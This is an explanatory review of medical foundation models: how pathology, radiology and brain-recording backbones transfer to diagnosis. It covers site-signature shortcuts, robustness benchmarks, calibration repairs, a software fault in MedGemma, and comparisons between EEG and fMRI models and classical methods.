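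The study also tested DeepGEM, an open tool that predicts the same mutation from unchanged embeddings. DeepGEM scored lower than EAGLE in both groups, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.75. Rakaee and colleagues conclude that adapting the whole model matters for performance in new hospitals. But the two tools were also trained on different data, and a review by Phuntsho and colleagues found no adaptation method that was consistently best.

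### When tools on one backbone fail together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can affect every application that depends on it. In a hospital, this could undermine the common safeguard of checking one tool's result against another's, because tools from two companies may miss the same patient if they share a backbone.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how often this happens in segmentation, the task of outlining a structure such as a polyp or a brain tumour. For each of five tasks, they trained four simple heads on each of 11 public backbones. They scored each outline by its overlap with the reference outline, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, and calculated how closely the scores of two tools rose and fell together across images.

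The average correlation between tools on the same backbone was 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, though this group also included pairs built on two closely related backbones. Between tools on different backbones, it was 0.23 to 0.68. Some images are hard for every model, but adjusting for difficulty did not remove the gap.

Different backbones did not guarantee independent errors either. To express this, the team calculated an effective number of tools:

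effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

M is the number of tools and ρ is the average correlation between their failures, where a failure is a score in roughly the lowest third. Four tools with a ρ of 0.5 would be equivalent to 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, independent tools. In the experiments, four tools on four different backbones were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent tools, depending on the task.

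Fine-tuning made the tools more alike on one task, outlining the optic cup in photographs of the eye. The correlation between tools on different backbones rose from 0.31 to about 0.6, and the effective number of tools among the four fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. On polyps, the effective number hardly changed.

The correlations for a shared backbone are probably higher than those between two commercial products, because Choi and colleagues trained every head for a task on the same labelled images, while two companies would normally use different data. Heads on the same backbone differed only in their random starting point. The study also did not test whether tools for different diseases fail together when they share a backbone.

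*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and finds that apparent excess can almost vanish under other assumptions. The gap that Choi and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for difficulty, but a different baseline could change its size.

Combining backbones may help. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) describes ELF, which merges the output of five pathology backbones and was more accurate than any of the five on the tasks tested. But a higher average score doesn't show how often all five fail on the same patient. Some faults, such as the racial gap in false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues found, don't come from the backbone, so changing or combining backbones may not remove them.

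A hospital can check for shared failures without knowing which backbones its suppliers used. Choi and colleagues recommend running the candidate tools on one set of held-out cases before buying, and counting how often they fail on the same case.

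## How does transfer to diagnosis go wrong?

A tool built on a well-tested backbone can score highly at the hospital that built it and fail elsewhere. It may have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, or it may meet patients and images unlike those in its training data. The team may also have damaged the backbone while adapting it, or installed software with an unnoticed fault. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix another.

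### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Every pathology laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently. These differences have no medical meaning, but pretraining teaches a backbone to capture whatever helps it predict the hidden part of an image, which can include the shade of pink a laboratory's stain produces. Researchers call the traces a laboratory leaves in its images a site signature.

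The hospital signature does harm when it correlates with the diagnosis in the labelled data, because a classifier can then learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, which is called shortcut learning. Suppose a team trains a tumour detector on equal numbers of slides from a cancer centre, where 80% show a tumour, and a general hospital, where 20% do. A classifier that labels every slide from the cancer centre "tumour" and every slide from the general hospital "no tumour" is right 80% of the time. At a third hospital, it would do no better than guessing.

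de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten pathology backbones encode the hospital. They took about 2,000 small image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the result would be 0.75. A value below 1 means that the centre shapes the embeddings more than the cancer does. Only one backbone, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74.

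Simple classifiers trained on UNI's embeddings identified the centre a patch came from 96% of the time, but its cancer type only 71% of the time. When Phikon-v2's embeddings led to the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that type came from the same centre as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases. If the centre made no difference, this would happen in about 20% of cases.

A larger test, PathoROB, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 backbones on about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

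PathoROB uses a revised index that leaves out uninformative neighbours:

robustness index = A / (A + B)

Here A is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from a different centre, and B is the number with a different class from the same centre. The index runs from 0 to 1, but the 2025 version has no upper limit, so their figures are not comparable. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range for the 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877. Some of the PathoROB team work for Aignostics, which cites the benchmark to promote its own backbone. But *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure on 20 backbones and ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, so robustness seems to be a fairly stable property of a backbone.

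Scanner differences in the embeddings do not always make the ranking of patients worse. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines, so the copies of a slide differed only in the scanner. They trained classifiers for tumour grade and three routine tumour markers on a public collection, using each of 14 backbones. AUROC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the scores shifted, so a score of 0.6 could mean different levels of risk on different scanners.

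The choice of laboratory or scanner can change the predicted outcome for an individual patient. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, trained tools to predict survival after bowel cancer from the embeddings of eight backbones. They tested the tools on 2,875 patients who each had one slide prepared in the UK and another prepared in Norway and scanned on five machines. For six of the backbones, two slides from the same patient received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. The figure was about 86% for Phikon-v2 and about 80% for Hibou-L.

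A laboratory can check whether a model depends on the scanner by scanning a hundred old slides on a second machine and counting how many patients the model puts in a different category. Radiologists cannot X-ray patients again just to test software, so they have to rely on external validation. A model that relies on a shortcut would still appear accurate if it were tested only at the hospital that supplied its training slides.

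### Training the signature out

The simplest corrections do not change the backbone. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each slide to a common standard, and batch correction removes systematic differences between hospitals from the embeddings. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues combined the two and still saw performance drop between centres.

Henriksen and colleagues changed the downstream tool's training to penalise it for giving different answers on the same piece of tissue from different scanners. Agreement between slides from the same patient then rose above 95% for six of the eight backbones. The team repeated the experiment with a tool that predicts whether an early bowel cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2 as the backbone, agreement rose from 83% to 97% and AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, probably because the tool now relied more on the tissue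 itself.

This method suits open backbones well, because a tool maker can use it without help from the backbone's developer. But it requires slides scanned on at least two machines. The team also had to choose the penalty strength separately for each backbone and task, and the best values ranged from 7.5 to 150. A penalty that was too strong made the tool consistent but less accurate.

Another option is to repair the backbone itself, so that every later tool benefits. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced a method called SPECTRA. The team used LoRA to fine-tune seven pathology backbones on a public set of tissue samples prepared with ten staining protocols and scanned on five machines. Training pulled together the embeddings of the same spot under different conditions and pushed apart those of different spots,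 without using diagnostic labels. The table shows four of the seven backbones, with AUROC averaged over 38 classification tasks on a public cancer collection not used in training.

| Backbone | Robustness index before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
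| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

The robustness gains are overstated because the team used the PathoROB index both to measure them and to decide when to stop training. The AUROC gains don't have this problem, but they are small. None of the tests measured diagnostic accuracy in a clinic.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tried a similar repair on ten backbones. According to the SPECTRA team, the paper had not described its training method as of September 2026, so others can download two of the repaired models but cannot repeat the repair on the other eight.

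Choosing a larger backbone is a less reliable fix. Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692, but Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship between robustness and the amount of data, the size of the model or its age. Both studies found that models trained on images together with text were relatively robust, although these models were not among the most accurate in the Stockholm tests.

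### Patients unlike those in training

A tool may also do worse for some groups of patients than for others. Sometimes the training data contain too few patients from a group. Sometimes the disease looks different or is more common in that group, or the hospitals that treat the group use different equipment.

*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists on 666 films from Stanford's CheXpert collection. The model detected disease about as well as the radiologists overall. But for all three conditions compared, the rate at which it missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, with especially large gaps for combinations of these, such as women of one race.

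The reported p-values are as low as about 10⁻²⁰⁶. A direct comparison on 666 films could not give a value that small, so the team probably compared many resampled versions of the same films. The gap is therefore stable within this sample, but it could be larger or smaller at another hospital.

Studies from 2026 suggest that such gaps can have two separate causes. One is using a single threshold for everyone, which led to the racial gap in false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues found. The other is poor ranking, which no choice of threshold can fix. EAGLE's weaker results for Asian patients in Boston are an example of this second problem.

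Small test sets hide both problems. The collapsed-lung tool in the earlier example had 50 positive test films. If five of them came from one ethnic group, a single missed case would lower the measured sensitivity for that group by 20 points. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, the team would need about 140 patients from that group with a collapsed lung. Few hospitals have that many from a small minority, so most would have to pool cases with other hospitals.

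For models pretrained on molecular data, such as gene sequences and protein measurements, it is often impossible to tell whose data they were trained on. Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, searched the abstracts of 4,719 publications from 2015 to 2024 and found that only 2.7% reported the participants' ancestry or ethnicity, rising from 2.0% in the first five years to 3.7% in the last two. Some of the papers may give this information in the full text.

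Where researchers do record ancestry, the imbalance is large. People of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in studies that link genetic variants to disease, but only 16% of the world's population. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues give the example of warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors can choose with the help of genetic variants. The variants that explain much of the difference in dose among Europeans explain much less among patients of African descent. A backbone pretrained on similar data could pass this weakness to every tool built on it, although the paper does not measure this for any particular model.

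### Diseases and images that pretraining did not cover

Pretraining favours distinctions that come up often in the data. The embeddings of a rare tumour type may be nearly the same as those of a common look-alike, so that no probe can separate the two.

In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, the model CONCH had the best overall results, but its lead was smaller when the condition was rare or training data were scarce. A ranking based on common cancers is therefore a poor guide for a team working on a rare one. The results also suggest that the diversity of pretraining data matters more than its volume.

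Differences in staining cause similar problems. The SPECTRA team tested whether each unmodified backbone could find the matching piece of tissue among 256 candidates. The backbones succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when the images came from different scanners, but only 56% to 83% of the time when the laboratories had used different versions of the standard pink-and-purple stain. Part of the difference arises because the stained samples were neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells. In a study of rare tumours by Chai and colleagues (2025), cited by Thiringer and colleagues, adding a few slides with varied stains to the downstream training data recovered part of the lost performance.

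Unlike photographs, three-dimensional scans vary in slice spacing. A hospital may record a CT slice every millimetre or every five millimetres. In *REFORM-3D*, Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026) resampled the same CT scan from a spacing of 1 mm to 3 mm and 5 mm, which changed the input to the backbone but not the anatomy. They measured how far the embeddings moved and whether a classifier trained at one spacing still worked at another.

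The VoCo backbone's embeddings changed less between scan spacings than those of the team's own model, Med3DINO, but classifiers built on VoCo transferred less well from one spacing to another. Stable embeddings are not enough for good transfer, because a backbone that gave every scan the same embedding would be perfectly stable but couldn't distinguish healthy scans from diseased ones.

The team also pretrained three versions of Med3DINO on the same 62,638 scans, changing only how training handled the spacing. One version had more stable embeddings, and another was better at recognising organs in new patients. Anyone choosing a 3D backbone has to decide which property their task needs and test at the spacings their scanners use.

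Developers sometimes state these limits themselves. Google says in its model card that it evaluated the first MedGemma mainly on single-image tasks and did not evaluate it on tasks that require comparing several images. A radiologist has to make that comparison to tell whether a shadow has grown since last year.

It can be hard to tell which data are new to a backbone. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 backbones on white blood cells from four public collections. They found that one collection matched the private data used to pretrain DinoBloom, a blood-cell model. The only collection DinoBloom had not been pretrained on was the one they used to train their classifiers. They therefore could not separate the effect of earlier exposure to the test images from the effect of the change of scanner.

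### Damage done while adapting the model

Even with a good backbone, a few labels may not be enough. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained linear probes on eight backbones and six collections of tissue images, using between 1% and 100% of the training labels. With 1% of the labels (2,620 images), probes for detecting cancer in lymph nodes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98. Sorting breast tissue into seven classes was much harder. With 10% of the labels (362 images), only four of the eight backbones reached an average F1 of 0.5.

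A probe trained on very few labels may give the same answer almost every time. On the breast images, with 1% of the labels (33 images), the probe on CLIP, a general image model, put 92% of the test images in one class and had an average F1 of 0.08. It still ranked first of the eight models for how well its scores matched its accuracy, because it was hardly ever confident. A team that looked only at this measure would have picked the worst classifier. Counting how often the probe gave each answer would show the problem.

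A paper may use more labels than it counts. In the 1% setting, Koyun trained on 1% of the labels but adjusted the scores with a full validation set, which made up 90% to 96% of all the labels used. For one collection of bowel polyps, it used 18 training images and 326 validation images. Koyun reports this and also gives results without the adjustment. A hospital that reads only the headline 1% figure might collect far too few cases.

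Fine-tuning can also remove useful information. After SPECTRA's training, accuracy on one tumour classification test fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The test used images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where diagnosis often correlates with hospital. The backbones may have lost only the ability to use hospital as a shortcut, or they may also have lost real information about the tumours. The experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations.

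After Google's medical training, the first 4B MedGemma also scored lower than the general model it came from on EHRQA, a benchmark of simulated health records (67.6% against 70.9%). The difference may be partly chance because the benchmark covers so few patients. Google also warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the exact wording of a question. A team can catch losses like these by repeating the backbone's original tests after fine-tuning. Stopping training early may also help. In SPECTRA, the best versions came after 100 to 200 of a planned 500 training steps.

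Fine-tuning results depend partly on chance. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, fine-tuned the same backbone three times with different random starting points and got F1 scores between 0.801 and 0.821 on scanners the model had not seen. A team that compares two methods after one run of each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

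The risk is greater if the team uses its test films to choose among versions of a tool. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the collapsed-lung tool, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and picks the best on its 50 positive test films. If the versions made independent errors, the best would typically catch 48 or 49 films, and the team would report a sensitivity of 96% or 98%. Real versions make similar errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. The team can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of patients and reporting results on another set it has not used before.

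Training and test sets can be too similar even when they are separate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) grouped the images in four pathology collections by embedding similarity, then trained probes on some groups and tested them on a dissimilar one. Average AUROC was 0.02 lower than with a random split on one collection and 0.23 lower on another, PanNuke. The researchers attribute the large drop to overlap in PanNuke, where images from the same patients and slides can appear in both training and test data.

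### Scores that no longer match the risk

If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 have the disease. Calibration can fail even when the ranking of patients stays the same. Let z be the weighted sum inside σ in the collapsed-lung probe's formula, and suppose a new scanner lowers z by 0.85 for every image. An image that would have scored 0.60 now scores 0.39 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. The AUROC is unchanged because the images are still in the same order, but the tool misses more collapsed lungs.

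Teams often repair calibration with temperature scaling, which divides z by one number, T:

p = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 pulls the scores toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them toward 0 and 1. In *PRISM*, Koyun found that temperature scaling greatly reduced the average gap between scores and actual frequencies in some cases, but failed to reduce it in 49 of 288. When a probe transferred badly to new data, a T fitted on the original data made the new scores worse. Temperature scaling also cannot undo the scanner effect in the example, because dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign, so the image's score stays below 0.5.

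More training data from the first hospital may not help. Koyun trained probes on lymph node images from one hospital and tested them on images from another, using data from five Dutch hospitals. Koyun also transferred probes between quite different tasks. Where the AUROC on the new data was below about 0.85, adding more of the original labels made calibration worse in 86% to 88% of cases. Above 0.85, it did so in only 1% to 8%. A probe that has learned the wrong pattern probably makes more confident errors as labels are added. The extreme cases came from transfers between different tasks, such as from bowel polyps to lymph nodes, which no hospital would attempt.

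The scanner effect calls for an offset, b, that shifts all the scores together:

p = σ(z + b)

Gao and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies cells in breast cancer tissue as dividing or not. They used images from three scanners and held out one scanner at a time. The network was a small ConvNeXt-T trained to imitate a fine-tuned version of the large backbone H-optimus-0. With the threshold from the other two scanners, its F1 on the held-out scanner was 0.765. The team then ran the large model on unlabelled images from the held-out scanner and chose the value of b that brought the small network's outputs closest to the large model's. F1 rose to 0.801, about the same as with a threshold chosen using expert labels (0.800). Five images were enough to come within 0.005 of that result.

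This works only if the large model is reliable on the new scanner. Other methods that use no labels rest on assumptions that can fail. Some estimate how common the condition is from the tool's own scores. On one scanner, a small network flagged 21% of the cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. The estimation methods treated the scanner's effect as a sign that dividing cells were rarer, and estimated their share at only 4% to 9%. Sharma and Tapadiva found a similar problem with blood cells, where adapting without labels appeared safe when every cell type was equally common in the test but failed when the proportions were realistic. A hospital therefore needs at least some labelled cases of its own to check that such a correction has worked.

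### A missing token

A software fault can lower accuracy without producing an error message. MedGemma converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them in one sequence with the words of the question. An end-of-image token marks where the image stops. Until July 2025, the first 4B version had no entry for this token in its vocabulary, the list that assigns a number to every token the model can process.

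A team that tested the model only on written questions would have missed the fault. With images, the model still answered, but somewhat less accurately. Google has not said by how many points the fault lowered accuracy. A hospital that validated the faulty version would have measured that version's accuracy correctly, but the results and the chosen threshold might not have applied to the repaired version.

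Mistakes in preparing images can have the same effect. Each backbone expects brightness and colour values on a particular scale, which its developer documents. In most of the tests in his reliability benchmark, Koyun used the scale for everyday photographs for three of the eight backbones instead of their own, and he warns that this confounds comparisons between the models. A hospital could make the same mistake when connecting a backbone to a new scanner.

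To catch later faults, a team can store the tool's answers for a few dozen reference images and rerun the same images after every update. That would not have caught the MedGemma fault, which was there from the start. To catch a fault like that, the team would have to repeat a published test on its own machine and compare the scores, which works only if the developer tested an intact copy. The SPECTRA team ran such a check before its experiments. It reproduced the published PathoROB scores to within 0.004 for every backbone in the published ranking except H-optimus-0, which scored 0.679 on one data set against a published 0.705. The team then used its own scores for that model both before and after fine-tuning.

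### When foundation models transfer better

Evidence from pathology suggests that ordinary image networks are usually more prone to these faults than foundation models are. Yajnik and colleagues compared twelve pathology backbones with two older image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. On images unlike the training images, the better pathology models, including Virchow2 and UNI2, lost about 0.07 in AUROC on average, while the ResNets and some early pathology models lost as much as 0.36. The pathology models were also less affected by noise, blur and changes of colour. The benefit of size levelled off at roughly 300 to 600 million parameters.

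The comparison favours the pathology models, because the team kept every network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on top. A developer using a ResNet would normally train the whole network for the task.

Gao and colleagues made a fairer comparison on dividing cells. They fine-tuned the large backbones with LoRA and trained small networks fully on the same expert labels, about 4,400 cells across the three scanners. The table gives the average F1 on the scanner that each model was not trained on.

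| Model | F1 on a new scanner |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, expert labels only | 0.711 |
| ConvNeXt-T, expert labels only | 0.736 |
| ResNet-18, also trained on unlabelled images from the new scanner | 0.769 |
| ConvNeXt-T, also trained on unlabelled images from the new scanner | 0.775 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 0.767 |
| H-optimus-0, fine-tuned | 0.814 |

The large backbones did better when no images from the new scanner were available. But a small network given unlabelled images from that scanner roughly matched UNI, the weakest of the four large backbones. A foundation model's advantage is therefore greatest when a tool must work on an unfamiliar scanner straight away, and smaller when the hospital can collect images and retrain. Similarly, MedGemma's lead over Gemma 3 was largest when both were fine-tuned on only a tenth of the data.

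Both small networks in Gao's study began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the study compares medical with general pretraining. A network trained from random weights would probably have done worse than either, but the study did not include one.

The large backbones are also slow. The four in Gao's study classified between 80 and 342 cells per second, and a single slide can contain thousands of candidate cells. The team trained a smaller network, ConvNeXt-T, to imitate H-optimus-0, and included unlabelled images from the new scanner in the training data. The smaller network reached an F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.814 for H-optimus-0, and ran at least 62 times as fast.

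## Are models of the brain a special case?

Large pretrained models usually beat small networks on tissue slides from an unfamiliar scanner. Their advantage is less dependable on brain recordings. For several diagnoses, classical statistics applied to measurements that experts chose decades ago do about as well as the large models. Brain recordings also raise their own privacy question, because they can reveal a person's identity as well as their illness.

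### What the models learn, and from whom

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Most EEG foundation models learn by filling in hidden stretches of the signal or by bringing the embeddings of related recordings closer together. Developers propose using them to detect seizures, score sleep, diagnose psychiatric and neurological illness, and run brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain activity.

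*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) introduces SleepFM, which learns to match the brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals of the same sleeper. The model's 585,000 hours of recordings come from about 65,000 people, most of them referred by doctors for a sleep study. The team proposes using it to predict future disease from one night's sleep.

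Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, which alter the image by only 1% to 2%. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) trained the CortexMAE models on 2,058 hours of scans from 980 volunteers aged 22 to 35. They flattened the brain's surface into a two-dimensional map, hid 90% of each 16-second clip and trained the models to restore the hidden part. BrainLM learned in a similar way from 6,700 hours of scans, according to *Advances in functional magnetic resonance imaging-based brain function mapping*. Developers hope such models will help diagnose autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and dementia.

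Researchers at New York University pretrained a model on structural MRI scans, which show the brain's anatomy, from 65,249 people, mostly middle-aged and older volunteers in the UK Biobank. They hid three-quarters of each scan during pretraining (Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues, *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, 2026). The proposed uses for BrainIAC, a model from Boston, include estimating dementia risk, tumour mutations and brain cancer survival, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*. Brainfound was trained on 3 million CT slices and 7 million MRI slices paired with doctors' reports, and *A multi-modal foundation model for brain disease diagnosis and medical imaging* presents it as a tool for diagnosis and report writing.

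### Why transfer is harder

Labelled collections of brain recordings are often tiny. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025), a set of 11 clinical tasks, includes data from 46 people for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 76 recordings for schizophrenia. In Lane's fMRI benchmark, each Alzheimer's test set has 41 people, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

The equipment varies too. The EEG collections in Kastrati's benchmark have 3, 19 or 64 channels. Some backbones accept only a fixed set of electrodes, so the team filled the missing ones with zeros. The interval between images in Lane's fMRI collections ranges from 0.7 to 3 seconds. These differences add to the site signature present in any hospital's data.

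Models can perform much worse on a new data set. Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, tested seizure detection on seven EEG collections. When they trained the probe on six and tested it on the seventh, every model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its performance. None did as well as a backbone with random weights whose probe was trained on labels from the target collection.

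A model can also pick up something that accompanies the condition. Many people with schizophrenia, unlike healthy volunteers, take antipsychotic drugs, which alter the EEG. Children with ADHD tend to move more in the scanner, and head motion creates false patterns in fMRI. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting drugs or movement. One sleep collection in Kastrati's benchmark separates a drug's effect from differences between people by recording the same 22 people on one night after the sleeping pill temazepam and on another after a placebo. Researchers can rarely make this kind of comparison in patients with a diagnosis, because patients need their treatment.

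Kontras and colleagues measured one such confounder, eye movement. In motor imagery, a common test for brain-computer interfaces, a person imagines moving a hand or foot after a cue on a screen. People may also glance towards the cue, and the electrodes pick up the eye movement. When the team removed slow signals and the first second after each cue, most EEG models' scores fell to a level consistent with guessing. The filtering may also have removed some genuine brain activity, but the unfiltered scores don't prove that the models detect intentions.

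The diagnostic labels are also uncertain. Experts disagree about the lightest stage of sleep, and psychiatrists diagnose from symptoms, without a laboratory test to settle doubtful cases. In Lane's benchmark for Parkinson's disease, the comparison group is people in the prodromal stage, who have early signs or a high risk of the disease but no diagnosis. Some of these "controls" may already have the disease process that the model is supposed to detect.

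### One person in both training and test sets

Brain recordings differ so much from person to person that a model can learn to recognise individuals. Skull shape, electrode placement and resting rhythms all make one person's recordings resemble each other, so putting recordings from the same person in both the training and test sets is a serious error.

Suppose a team records 40 people for ten minutes each, 20 with depression and 20 without. It cuts the recordings into 2,400 ten-second segments and picks 480 at random for testing. Nearly everyone has segments in both the training and the test set. The classifier can learn that a certain rhythm belongs to person 12, and that person 12 has depression. If it recognises the person in 90% of the test segments and guesses on the rest, it scores 95%. On new patients it could only guess, so its accuracy would be 50%.

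The remedy is to split by person, so the team could train on 32 people and test on the other eight. The score will probably be lower and much less certain, because 480 segments from eight people provide little more information about new patients than eight cases do. The team can repeat the split many times so that everyone is tested.

The same rule applies to repeat visits. Yu and colleagues used an Alzheimer's collection with 6,471 scans from 1,817 people, and kept each person's scans together. Thapa and colleagues did the same for sleepers who had several recordings.

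Pretraining can cause the same error in another way, since the backbone may have processed the test subjects' recordings before the classifier was trained. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) excluded all validation and test participants from pretraining. Yu and colleagues left BrainIAC out of their Alzheimer's comparison because several of the external test datasets were in its pretraining data. Kontras and colleagues flag the overlaps they know of.

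Splitting one person's recordings between the training and test sets is legitimate when the product will be calibrated on its user's own data. This is often true of brain-computer interfaces, so testing on the same person's later sessions matches real use. A diagnostic tool is used on new patients, so it should be tested on people who are not in the training set.

### Do pretrained models beat simpler methods?

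Kastrati and colleagues split their data strictly by person. They fine-tuned three EEG backbones (BENDR, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM) and compared them with two classical methods, a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, which separate groups using hand-chosen features such as signal strength in each frequency band. The table reports balanced accuracy, the share of each class that a method gets right, averaged across classes, so guessing between two classes scores 0.5.

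| Task | Better classical method | Best of three backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal or normal EEG | 0.722 | 0.838 |
| Epilepsy | 0.531 | 0.740 |
| Parkinson's, on a data set not used in training | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| Mild brain injury | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.679 | 0.545 |
| Seizure detection | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| Sleep stages (six classes) | 0.671 | 0.192 |

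A pretrained backbone scored best on seven of the 11 tasks, though not always the same one. LaBraM, the strongest overall, beat both classical methods on six. The sleep result is close to guessing (0.167). Those recordings had only three channels, and the team suspects that BENDR and Neuro-GPT could not use channels absent from their pretraining data. Several other gaps are too small for the data to resolve. LaBraM's score on mild brain injury, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.173 over five runs.

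Newer benchmarks, with larger collections and newer models, disagree. Kontras and colleagues trained linear probes using 42 data sets and about 260,000 hours of EEG. EEG models did not consistently beat general time-series models, which had not been pretrained on EEG. For seizure detection, the team scored each model from 0 to 1 on how many seizures it caught at different false-alarm rates. A backbone with random weights averaged 0.44, and the two best pretrained ones, NeuroLM and REVE, averaged 0.55. Most of the others were within 0.05 of the random one.

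*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of pretraining. It compares 30 EEG foundation models with 25 task-specific models on 57 tasks from 23 data sets, and the foundation models performed better on most tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained ten of the architectures twice, once from the published weights and once from random ones. Pretraining improved performance by 8.2% on average with all the labelled data, but by only 0.4% with 2% of the labels.

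That pattern conflicts with the usual expectation that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce, which held for MedGemma on medical images. Evidence from other brain data is mixed. Mass General Brigham describes BrainIAC as especially good with little training data, and SleepFM fine-tuned on a tenth of its Stanford labels beat a model that was trained on five times as many labels but used only patients' basic characteristics.

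The two EEG benchmarks disagree partly because their methods differ. A linear probe can use only what is already easy to extract from the embeddings, whereas in Chen's pretraining experiment the whole model could change. Kontras and colleagues found that replacing the probe with a small network that processes the night's recording in sequence largely closed the gap to specialised sleep models. The baselines also differed. Nearly all of Chen's were deep networks, which need more data than the classical methods that did well on Kastrati's small datasets. A hospital choosing an EEG tool should therefore ask for a comparison with both deep networks and classical methods.

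Lane and colleagues found a sharp division in fMRI. The table compares the flat-map version of CortexMAE with their simple baseline, which uses only the correlations between the activity of 400 brain regions. Values are in per cent.

| Task | Correlations only | CortexMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| ADHD | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 58.6 | 62.4 |
| Parkinson's disease | 58.0 | 58.8 |
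| Which of 21 tasks the person is doing | 82.4 | 98.9 |
| Which of 24 kinds of object the person is looking at | 7.4 | 31.0 |

None of the fMRI models they tested, including those of other groups, reliably beat the baseline on the four diagnoses, and scores near 60% would be of little use in a clinic. CortexMAE was far better at recognising what a person was doing, a task with thousands of examples and unambiguous labels. More data may also help with diagnosis. Ye and colleagues varied their pretraining set from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings and found that, for the same computing budget, adding recordings improved more tasks than using a larger model.

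For structural MRI, Yu and colleagues compared deep networks with a linear model that uses 178 measurements of the volume and surface of brain regions. The linear model did about as well as the pretrained networks at diagnosing Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and epilepsy and at detecting a tumour mutation. Some tests were too small to detect a modest difference (the epilepsy test had 81 people), so these results don't prove that the methods are equal. Pretraining helped when labels were plentiful. With 62,890 training scans, the team's best pretrained model estimated age with an average error of 2.54 years, and the linear model's error was one to two years larger than those of the pretrained models.

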